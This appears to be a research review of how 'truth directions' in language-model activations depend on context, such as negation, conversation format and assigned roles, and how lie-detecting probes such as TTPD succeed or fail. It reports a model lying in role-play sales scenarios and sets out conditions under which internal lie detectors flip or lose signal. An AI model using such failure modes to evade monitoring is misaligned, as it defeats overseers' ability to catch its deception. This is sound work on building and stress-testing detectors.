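# When a concept's direction in a language model depends on context: truth, negation, prompt framing and language

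## Directions, probes and what it means for a direction to depend on context

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. For many concepts, examples with the concept and examples without it separate along some direction in the space of activations. Truth is the best-known case. But a direction that separates true statements from false ones in one context can fail in another, or reverse, so that false statements register as true. This matters because a direction that worked everywhere would let a simple instrument compare what a model outputs with its internal state. "Context" here means whatever surrounds or shapes the statement, including a "not" inside it, the sentences before it, an instruction, an assigned role, or the language.

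Researchers disagree about why this happens, whether some part of the direction holds in every context, and whether the model uses that part. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the largest commercial models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an update for every token from its vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers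 and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a token's activation at a given layer is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Most studies of truth take the activation at or near the end of the statement, often at the full stop, because information flows only forwards in these models. In "The earth is round", an example from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), the activation for "The" contains no information about "round", but an activation at the end can contain information about the whole sentence. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) provides causal evidence for using activations near the end. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, swapped in activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".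 Swaps at the statement's last word and closing punctuation were among the few that had much effect.

### Finding a direction and scoring it

The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference of means. This involves running the model on statements labelled true or false, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting the false average from the true average. The resulting vector points from false to true.

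The other common method is logistic regression. It fits a vector w so that 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)) is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The vector x is the activation minus the average activation of the training set, and w·x is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Both methods yield a probe, a simple classifier that scores an activation by how far it lies along a direction. The probe classifies a statement as true if its score is positive and false if it is negative.

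Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose truth lies along one direction and another feature, such as the topic, lies along a second direction not quite at right angles to the first. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from the topic. Marks and Tegmark prove that for bell-shaped clouds of data with equal spread, logistic regression finds the difference of means multiplied by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the matrix that records how activations vary within each class. So the best vector for reading a concept generally differs from the vector along which the model stores it. For this reason, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats linear storage and linear reading as separate assumptions. It also shows that even under both assumptions, the number of features a model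 can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons. That many directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so we should expect some interference.

The method used to find a direction can change how strongly that direction affects the model's output. In one of Marks and Tegmark's experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, difference-of-means and logistic-regression probes trained on statements about cities were similarly accurate on statements about Spanish words. But adding the difference-of-means vector to the activations of false statements moved the model 77 percent of the way to treating them as true, compared with 13 percent for the logistic-regression vector.

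Three measures recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of statements a probe labels correctly, and guessing gives 50 percent when half the statements are true. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and near 0 when the ranking is almost entirely reversed. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a badly placed threshold lowers accuracy but doesn't change AUROC. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so even a cosine of 0.3 between two truth directions is much larger than chance would typically produce.

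### One concept, one direction

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction goes back to vectors for single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues observed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a fixed vector that could be added to any word. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with the modern version, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

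Such directions are plausible because much of a network's computation consists of linear maps, which handle directions with little distortion, and because probes and interventions have found usable directions for sentiment, gender, refusal and truth. But the strong claim that every feature is a direction has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong claim "almost certainly false" for models of this type, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well.

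Lee and colleagues argue that one can't say whether a concept is a direction without specifying the model, the layer, the exact concept and the set of examples. They cite a study by Nanda and colleagues of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white discs were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99 percent. "My" refers to the player to move, who alternates between black and white, so a direction that stays fixed for mine and yours must reverse for black and white at every turn. Someone looking for "black" would therefore have found a direction that flips with context, even though the same direction consistently separates "mine" from "yours".

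The survey also distinguishes two claims that papers often conflate. The first is that a linear probe can read a concept from the activations, and the second is that the model's later computation uses what the probe reads. A good probe score supports only the first claim. Supporting the second requires an intervention such as steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing how its behaviour changes.

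### The failure on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals, inventions and chemical elements. For most topics, they took a table of facts, wrote a true sentence from one row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by substituting a value from another row. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to keep it from learning the topic instead of truth. Average accuracy was between 71 and 83 percent, depending on the language model, which suggested that the activations contained information about truth that generalized across topics.

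Nearly all the sentences were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters, and tested it on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On science facts, accuracy fell from 81–83 percent on the original sentences to 37–41 percent on the negated ones. On companies, it fell from 72–77 percent to 43–56 percent. Five of the six classifiers scored below chance on negated sentences. Adding negated sentences from the other topic to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–63 percent. They concluded that the classifier had learned some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

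Adding negated statements to the training data worked better for Marks and Tegmark. They wrote short, unambiguous statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", together with a negated version of each set, and trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on city statements and their negations generalised better than probes trained on the affirmative statements alone. Most of the gain came on negated statements about Spanish words, a topic absent from the training data. The share of negated sentences in training may help explain why Levinstein and Herrmann got a different result. For their science-facts test, they had added 550 negated sentences to some 16,000 affirmative ones, so the classifier could fit nearly all its training data without learning to handle negation. Marks and Tegmark paired every affirmative statement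 with its negation.

They also proposed that a model might represent truth along one direction and, along another, how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. The two features agree in affirmative sentences, but in "Beijing is not in China" the association is still strong and the sentence is false. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences would therefore learn a blend of the two features. Adding negated sentences to the training data would penalise the probe for relying on association.

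### General and context-specific components

This mechanism suggests a notation. Write d_c for the concept's direction in context c, meaning the difference between the average activations of true and false statements in that context. Then

d_c = g + s_c

where g is the general component, shared by all the contexts under consideration, and s_c is the context-specific component, present only in context c or in a group of contexts like it. The split needs a convention, because one can always move a bit of g into every s_c. The simplest is to let g be the average of the d_c. With two contexts the specific components are then exact opposites, s_2 = −s_1, and for affirmative and negated statements these parts correspond to what Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, call the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P.

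Changes in context other than negation also affect probes. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that, in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, a probe's output for a sentence changes with the sentences before it, including some that should make no difference. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a short exchange announcing "opposite day" is enough to put false answers on the "factual" side of a probe in Gemma 3 27B.

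### Position, strength and angle

A probe may fail in a new context because the average position of all the activations has shifted, or because d_c has changed in length or angle. Each change has different symptoms, which are easy to see in an example with small numbers.

For example, in a two-dimensional space, true statements in context 1 might average (0.5, 1) and false ones (−0.5, −1), so d_1 = (1, 2). A probe along d_1 scores a statement by adding its first coordinate to twice its second, so the average true statement scores 2.5 and the average false one −2.5. If individual statements scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, the probe's AUROC in context 1 is 0.94.

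Suppose that in context 2 every activation moves by (2, 1) and nothing else changes. All scores rise by 4, to averages of 6.5 for true statements and 1.5 for false ones. The probe now labels nearly everything true and its accuracy drops towards 50 percent, but its AUROC is still 0.94. Subtracting the new context's own average fixes this, if there are enough examples to estimate it. Bürger and colleagues found this problem in LLaMA3-8B, where affirmative and negated statements needed slightly different thresholds.

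If the position stays the same but the direction is half as long, so that d_2 = (0.5, 1), the average scores shrink to 1.25 and −1.25. The scatter doesn't change, so AUROC falls to 0.79. A weaker signal can bring a probe down to chance but never below it. Bürger and colleagues also saw a similar effect, in which projections onto their truth direction shrank as statements got longer. They compensated by multiplying each projection by the square root of the number of tokens.

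A change of angle can cause a worse error, a flip, in which the probe systematically classifies true statements as false and false ones as true. If true statements in context 2 average (0.5, −1) and false ones average (−0.5, 1), then d_2 = (1, −2). The probe along d_1 gives the average true statement a score of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and the average false one +1.5. In general, the average true score minus the average false score in context 2 is the dot product d_1·d_2, which is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Lengths are positive, so this difference is negative exactly when the angle exceeds 90 degrees.

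In the notation above, this example has g = (1, 0), s_1 = (0, 2) and s_2 = (0, −2). If we hold g fixed and vary the size of the specific component, we get the following results.

| s_1 | d_1 | d_2 | Angle | AUROC of the d_1 probe in context 1 | AUROC of the d_1 probe in context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 53° | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 90° | 0.84 | 0.50 |
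| (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 127° | 0.94 | 0.17 |

Since (g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|², a probe from one of two contexts flips in the other exactly when the specific component is longer than the general one. Testing the probe only in its original context would not reveal this, because the table shows that it performs better there as the specific component grows. A probe along g alone would have an AUROC of 0.76 in both contexts in every row, so someone testing only in context 1 would discard it in favor of the probe along g + s.

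The whole range of angles occurs in real models. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, then at right angles to it, and finally aligned with it in later layers. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. Levinstein and Herrmann's 37 percent accuracy is a milder case, but a misplaced threshold cannot explain it. On a balanced test set, a probe that ranks statements correctly is at least 50 percent accurate at any threshold, so some of the ranking must have reversed.

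The 90-degree rule holds as stated for difference-of-means probes. A logistic-regression probe points along Σ⁻¹d_1, so the rule applies to the angle after rescaling the space by the spread of the data (its covariance, Σ). Two directions less than 90 degrees apart can be more than 90 degrees apart after this rescaling. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a cosine similarity adjusted for spread predicts almost perfectly how well a truth probe transfers from one domain to another (R² of at least 0.95).

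Success in two contexts is weak evidence that a direction is general. Unless d_1 and d_2 point in exactly opposite directions, some vector between them gives true statements a higher average score than false ones in both contexts. In 4,096 dimensions, the same is possible for many contexts at once, because some vector has a positive dot product with every d_c as long as no d_c is a linear combination of the others. It is therefore easy to find a direction that fits every context in the training data, and a convincing test has to use contexts that weren't used to find it.

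## The two-direction model: one truth direction that holds and one that flips with negation

Bürger and colleagues give the most explicit account of why truth probes fail on negated statements. They propose that true and false statements separate along two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of the two, and the t_P part points the wrong way on negated statements. The team fitted both directions to affirmative and negated statements, then tested whether t_G still separated true from false on topics, sentence types and dialogues left out of the fit.

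### The statements

The data cover six topics: the countries of cities (1,496 statements), English translations of Spanish words (354), symbols of chemical elements (186), classes of animals (164), home countries of inventors (406) and assorted scientific facts (561). Most statements follow a template, such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'", while the scientific facts vary in form. Every statement has a negated version with "not" inserted, which reverses its truth value.

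Each topic also has 500 statements with two parts joined by "and" and 500 with two parts joined by "or". Bürger and colleagues made each part of an "and" statement true with probability 1/√2, about 71 percent, independently of the other part, so that half of the "and" statements are true. If each part were true 50 percent of the time, only 25 percent of the "and" statements would be true.

They fed the statements one at a time to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Gemma-7B-Instruct, LLaMA2-13B-chat and the base version of LLaMA3-8B gave similar results, which is why the paper's title includes "universal". All four models have 7 to 13 billion parameters.

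### The equation and its fit

For a statement in dataset i, where each topic has one affirmative and one negated dataset, the activation a is approximately

a ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P

The vector μ_i is the dataset's average activation, so it includes what the statements share, such as topic and grammar. The truth label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P each have 4,096 entries and are the same for all datasets.

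Bürger and colleagues found t_G and t_P by ordinary least squares, choosing the two vectors that minimise the total squared distance between the actual activations and the ones the equation predicts. They used equal numbers of statements from each dataset so that the cities dataset wouldn't dominate the fit.

If each dataset contains as many true statements as false ones, we can write the solution down directly. Let d_A be the average true activation minus the average false one for affirmative statements, and d_N the same difference for negated statements. Putting p = +1 into the equation gives d_A = 2(t_G + t_P), and putting p = −1 gives d_N = 2(t_G − t_P). Adding and subtracting these gives

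t_G = (d_A + d_N) / 4
t_P = (d_A − d_N) / 4

So t_G points along the average of the two difference vectors, and t_P points along their difference. Apart from a factor of 2, they are the general component g and the specific component s from the previous section.

For a single topic, the equation always holds, because we can write any two vectors as a sum and a difference of two others. It can fail only if the same t_G and t_P must fit every topic. To test this, Bürger and colleagues left out one topic at a time, fitted the directions to the other five, and classified the statements on the missing topic by the sign of their projection. t_G was highly accurate on both affirmative and negated statements. t_P was highly accurate on affirmative statements, but its accuracy on negated ones was near zero because it classified nearly all true statements as false and false statements as true.

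This test subtracted the held-out topic's average activation from each of its activations before classifying them. That removes any shift in position, so the test measures only the directions. However, a working lie detector that classifies one sentence at a time wouldn't have that average.

### What t_P records

Four sentences about Paris show what the product τp stands for.

| Sentence | τ | p | τp | Position relative to the dataset average |
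|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

The product τp is +1 in both sentences about France and −1 in both sentences about Spain. It shows whether the named city and country match, with or without the "not". We can therefore read t_P as a signal for whether the claim without "not" is true. Reversing that signal when the sentence contains "not" gives the truth of the whole sentence. In symbols, τ = p × τp, because p² = 1.

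Suppose the activations represented only the match (τp) along one direction and the polarity (p) along another. A linear probe would then compute some score α·τp + β·p. Ranking true statements above false ones would require a positive α for affirmative statements and a negative α for negated ones, so no single linear probe could work for both. Since t_G does work for both, the network must already have combined the "not" with the claim by layer 12 and represented the result along a direction that a linear probe can read.

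It's unclear whether t_P represents the truth of the un-negated claim or the strength of association between two names, which Marks and Tegmark had proposed as the feature that interferes with probes. The two nearly always coincide in these datasets. Separating them would require sentences like "Sydney is the capital of Australia", where the association is strong but the claim is false.

Bürger and colleagues projected 3,960 comparisons of numbers, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", onto the two directions and found that true and false comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P. They infer that the network treats these sentences as neither affirmative nor negated, which amounts to setting p to 0. But the sentences contain no "not", so if t_P tracked the truth of the un-negated claim, it should separate them just as it separates affirmative sentences about cities. Association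 would explain why it doesn't, because fifty-one and sixty-two are not linked in the way Paris and France are. This evidence is at most suggestive, since number comparisons differ from the other statements in several ways.

The number comparisons are also why the authors describe the plane by t_G and t_P rather than by the affirmative and negated truth directions, t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P. Both pairs span the same plane, and a linear probe can read the same things from either, but the comparisons align with t_G alone, and neither t_A nor t_N would describe them as simply.

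### Whether two directions are enough

Bürger and colleagues next asked how many directions the truth-related differences occupy. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

To remove variation unrelated to truth, they subtracted each dataset's average from its activations, then averaged the true and false statements in each dataset separately. This left twelve points for the affirmative statements, two for each topic. The first principal component accounted for about 60 percent of the variance among these points, far more than any other. When they added the negated statements, two components stood out and together accounted for more than 60 percent of the variance. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with t_G, and the second had a cosine similarity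 of 0.93 with t_P. Some mismatch is inevitable because principal components are always at right angles, while t_G and t_P need not be. Adding the "and" and "or" statements produced no sizable third component.

The model uses only two directions for twelve combinations of topic and polarity, and up to 40 percent of the truth-related variance lies outside the plane they span. A second experiment gives some idea of what is there. Bürger and colleagues removed the plane from the training activations by subtracting each activation's component along t_G and its component along the part of t_P at right angles to t_G. They then fitted a new truth direction to what remained.

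True and false statements about cities were still separable, so the activations contain other features that correlate with truth within a topic, and a probe trained on one topic can learn these instead of t_G. When trained on affirmative and negated statements from all the topics, the new direction no longer generalised, which suggests that the plane had held most of what the topics share.

The one exception came when the training data included "and" statements, and the new direction again separated true from false among both "and" and "or" statements. Compound sentences therefore have some truth-related structure of their own outside the plane. Bürger and colleagues consider this structure minor because it never appeared as a sizeable third component, and because adding compound sentences to the ordinary training data, with the plane left in, improved the separation only marginally. They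 don't rule out further structure for other kinds of sentence.

### How far negation turns the direction

The equation also determines how badly an affirmative probe fails. Write G and P for the lengths of t_G and t_P. By the same algebra as in the previous section, the dot product of t_A and t_N is G² − P². Their squared lengths are G² + P² + 2 t_G·t_P and G² + P² − 2 t_G·t_P. If t_A and t_N are equally long, then t_G·t_P must be 0 and both squared lengths equal G² + P². Dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths gives

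cos(t_A, t_N) = (G² − P²) / (G² + P²)

and, solving for the ratio,

P / G = √((1 − cos) / (1 + cos))

A single measured cosine therefore tells us how much of the affirmative direction survives negation.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Vicidomini, an independent researcher, measured this cosine in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false) and computed t_A and t_N as differences between averages. In layer 14 their cosine was −0.415. The formula then gives P/G = √(1.415/0.585), so t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G.

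A ratio above 1 implies a flip, and Vicidomini found one. On facts left out of the fit, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually scored false statements higher than true ones. The general direction, computed from the sum of t_A and t_N, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the same negated statements, so the model's activations still contained the information needed to classify them.

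The flip is stronger than the simplest version of the equation predicts. With equal lengths, equal scatter for both kinds of statement and bell-shaped distributions, an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and a cosine of −0.415 would give an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated ones. At least one of these assumptions therefore fails in this model. If the lengths are unequal, the true ratio of P to G is a bit closer to 1 than 1.56, but it is still above 1, because a negative dot product requires P to exceed G whatever the lengths are.

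### Finding t_P without polarity labels

Vicidomini also recovered t_P without marking which sentences were negated. The method takes the difference between the activations of a true sentence and a false one, for many such pairs, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the dominant direction among these differences. It doesn't require labels for which sentence in a pair is true, because swapping the two only reverses the sign of the difference, which still lies along the same line.

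Vicidomini applied this to a pool that mixed affirmative and negated sentences. In layer 15 the dominant direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the t_P computed from labels, and only 0.157 with t_G.

The two-direction equation explains why the decomposition finds t_P first. Affirmative pairs differ by 2(t_G + t_P) and negated pairs by 2(t_G − t_P), so across both sets the differences spread along t_G in proportion to G² and along t_P in proportion to P². Because P is 1.56 times G, the spread along t_P is about 2.4 times as large. In LLaMA3-8B the first principal component was close to t_G instead, which suggests that G is larger than P there. That would fit the failure Bürger and colleagues describe in that model, where negated statements separate poorly along the affirmative direction rather than separating in reverse.

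Methods that search for a truth direction without labels may mistakenly pick the one that flips with negation, because it may be the strongest truth-related direction in a mixed set of affirmative and negated sentences.

When every sentence is affirmative, t_G and t_P always appear in the same combination, so the equation also predicts that a second dimension will add nothing. On 45 pairs of common facts, all affirmative, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.931 for a classifier using two dimensions.

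This replication is limited because Vicidomini ran the polarity experiment on only one small model, although other parts of the paper cover fourteen. It also isn't entirely independent of the original work, since Nadler commented on an earlier version of the first part. A ratio like 1.56 describes only one layer, and Poulis and colleagues found that t_P dominates in early layers and t_G in the middle ones.

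### A lie detector built on t_G

If t_G is general, a detector built on it should identify false statements better than a probe that can use any direction. Bürger and colleagues built such a detector and named it TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. They train it on affirmative and negated statements in four steps.

1. Fit t_G by least squares, as above.
2. Fit a polarity direction that points from negated to affirmative statements, using logistic regression.
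3. Project every training activation onto both directions, and multiply the projection onto t_G by the square root of the number of tokens in the statement.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the two resulting numbers.

The polarity direction in step 2 separates negated from affirmative sentences regardless of truth. TTPD uses it to move the threshold, because the two kinds of sentence need slightly different ones. The polarity direction is different from t_P, which TTPD does not use.

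The scaling in step 3 roughly corrects for the weaker signal in longer statements. On the scientific facts, the squared projection onto t_G fell roughly as the number of tokens to the power −0.78, and on their negations to the power −0.96 (both ±0.17). The authors rounded the exponent to −1 and warn that the estimate is probably well off. They guess that longer text activates more concepts while the length of the activation vector stays about the same, leaving less for each concept.

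They compared TTPD with logistic regression on the full activations and with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues that looks for a truth direction without using truth labels. The table gives average accuracy in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and the ± figures are standard deviations across training runs on different random samples.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
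| Topics absent from training | 93.9 ± 0.3% | 94.5 ± 0.7% | 82.3 ± 5.6% |
| "And" and "or" statements | 75.1 ± 0.4% | 70.2 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 3.6% |
| Role-play replies | 95 ± 2% | 79 ± 8% | 73 ± 12% |

On new topics, TTPD has no advantage over logistic regression. Both were trained on affirmative and negated sentences, which seems to be enough when the test sentences closely resemble the training sentences. The two also perform similarly on two larger, messier collections of statements that are close in form to the training data.

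TTPD's advantage appears when the form of the text changes. The advantage is modest for compound sentences, where TTPD's 75 percent accuracy is still far from reliable. t_G ranks these statements fairly well, so part of the loss may come from TTPD's threshold, which was set using only simple sentences. For number comparisons, TTPD was 98 percent accurate on "larger than" and 97 percent on "smaller than", against 90 and 87 percent for logistic regression. Logistic regression's accuracy on these comparisons varied by 13 to 15 points between training samples, compared with 1 or 2 points for TTPD.

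This instability may arise because logistic regression can put weight on any of 4,096 dimensions, including the topic-specific features that remain after removing the plane, and which of them it relies on can change with the sample. TTPD uses only two numbers, and the first comes from a direction that is essentially a difference of means averaged over topics and polarities.

### The role-play test

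The widest gap in the table comes from the smallest test, which uses 26 scenarios by Pacchiardi and colleagues, each in two versions. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who urgently needs to sell a house, and a buyer asks about bugs. The house has hidden termites in one version and no infestation in the other. Neither version instructs the model to lie, but the termites give the agent a reason to. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct wrote four replies to each of the 52 prompts, and the researchers cut each reply off after its first sentence.

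Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand into 55 clearly truthful ones, 49 clear lies, 23 ambiguous truthful replies, 18 ambiguous lies and 63 that fitted none of these groups. The 95 percent refers to the 104 clear cases. TTPD classified 99 percent of the truthful replies and 90 percent of the lies correctly. The figures for logistic regression were 91 and 57 percent, so most of its errors were missed lies. On ambiguous lies, such as an agent admitting to a minor termite problem a year ago, both methods were 68 percent accurate.

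A 90 percent detection rate means that about 44 of the 49 lies were detected. If the replies were independent, a sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate from about 78 to 96 percent. The uncertainty is larger than that because replies to the same prompt are not independent. The ± figures don't include this uncertainty, because they come from repeating the training, not from drawing new lies.

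A detector could also score well here by recognising the incentive to lie, since the model lied in most scenarios that gave it one. Bürger and colleagues tested for this possibility on the replies that were honest despite such an incentive, of which there were only six. TTPD classified 90 percent of them as true, compared with 77 percent for CCS and 62 percent for logistic regression.

The headline accuracy also varies between versions of the work. Bürger and colleagues report 93.8 ± 1.5 percent for the same 52 scenarios in their NeurIPS slides. In their abstract on the conference website, they report 82 percent for real-world lies, 11 points better than a previous approach. TTPD's lead over earlier methods is therefore more consistent across versions than its accuracy.

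The authors acknowledge that they tested only two new sentence types and a small set of scenarios, and that they don't know whether the results carry over to larger models or to models that also process images. They also note that using t_P together with t_G would separate true from false statements better than TTPD does, and much better in Gemma-7B, but only if the detector could reliably tell whether the model was treating a sentence as affirmative or negated.

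### Longer conversations and other contexts

In both the role-play replies and the training statements, the sentence to classify came last. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested what happens when more text follows it. They turned 5,202 of the statements into short conversations in which an assistant states something true or false, then extended the conversations with unrelated small talk. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. The researchers wrote the assistant's lines in advance, so the false ones are only false statements, not lies.

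Linear probes trained on bare statements transferred well to the short conversations but very poorly to the extended ones, where TTPD did similarly badly. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens attribute these failures to small talk drawing the last token's attention away from the earlier claim. A shift in the average activation can't explain the failures, because the researchers subtracted that average for each format and topic before testing.

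The remedy they tried fits that explanation. They ended every conversation, in training and in testing, with the same request for the model to consider whether the conversation contained a lie, and accuracy on the long conversations rose sharply. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so some of the gain comes from ending every text the same way.

This failure differs from the one with negation, where the truth signal is present at the last token but points the wrong way along the affirmative direction. After small talk, the last token may carry little signal about the earlier statement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a related weakness in truth probes trained on bare statements, as in the work of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, which can perform poorly on text in a chat format.

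Any context with two values can be added to the equation in the same way as polarity. Suppose q is +1 for plain statements and −1 when the model has been told to answer falsely. Then

a ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P + τ q t_Q + τ p q t_PQ

where t_Q is the part of the truth signal that reverses with the instruction, and t_PQ the part that reverses with either change but not with both. If all the training statements are plain, q is always +1, and least squares has no way to tell t_G from t_Q. The "general" direction it returns is their sum. On negated statements that sum works as well as ever, but under the instruction it becomes t_G − t_Q, and a probe along the sum flips if t_Q is longer than t_G, by the same algebra as before. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a paper on probes under assigned roles, makes this comparison directly: *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) puts the role in the place of polarity,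 and the answer the role prescribes in the place of t_P.

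## The view that the flip belongs to early layers and weaker models

Bürger and colleagues measured t_G and t_P at a single layer, so the two directions may reflect an intermediate step in computing truth rather than the result. On this view, a model processing "Paris is not in Spain" first represents whether Paris and Spain match, then combines that with the "not", and from then on represents the truth of the whole sentence along one direction. A probe would flip only at layers before the combination, or in a model too weak to carry it out.

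Marks and Tegmark proposed a version of this view in 2023 to explain why the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements rotate into alignment across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. They suggested that early layers represent a feature such as close association, and that later layers give more weight to a more abstract feature.

### The change across layers

To test how much the choice of layer matters, Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,116 affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, but those in the middle layers transferred well. No probe was trained on negated statements, so the improvement must come from a change in the model's activations.

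They also measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the variance and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had used in the closely related LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was shrinking.

If t_G and t_P are at right angles, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the two vectors, and the formula from the previous section gives the angle between the affirmative and negated truth directions. At layer 7 the cosine is (0.1 − 0.38) / (0.1 + 0.38) = −0.58, an angle of about 126 degrees, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should flip on negated ones. At layer 12 the angle is 90 degrees, so the probe should be near chance. After that the angle falls below 90 degrees.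 Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane reflects a transition and is not a universal property of truth directions.

Their description of the early signal as sentence polarity can't be quite right, because their training statements were all affirmative, so polarity could not have helped a probe tell the true ones from the false ones. The early probes must have picked up something that varies among affirmative statements, such as whether the city and the country match.

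The evidence for this shift from t_P to t_G comes only from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the one model for which Poulis and colleagues give the shares of t_P and t_G. They also tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2b-it and Gemma-2-9b-it, and report strong transfer between simple, negated and "and" statements in all three.

### How the model combines "not" with a claim

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports this timing. It studied the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By layer 4, a linear classifier could detect almost perfectly from the activation at "amphibian" whether the prompt contained the "not". Around layer 14, attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, brought a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", for example, this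 representation favoured the word "solid". Blocking attention around this layer sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. In the instruction-tuned version, t_G overtakes t_P between layers 12 and 16, a range that includes layer 14.

The same experiments show that the un-negated claim still influences the answer after this point. Attention around layer 17 pushed the model back towards the answer that would be right without the "not". Disabling late attention raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 percent.

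Researchers also disagree about whether models compute the meaning of "not Y". Zhou and colleagues think they mostly do, and that suppressing Y plays a smaller part. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that models suppress the original answer, such as "Madrid", and promote a default answer from the same category, such as "Paris". They argue that models don't use the original answer to work out what to exclude. Such a mechanism would be a poor basis for a general truth direction. But both teams studied how models complete a sentence, and models may evaluate a finished statement differently.

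### Which models have a consistent direction

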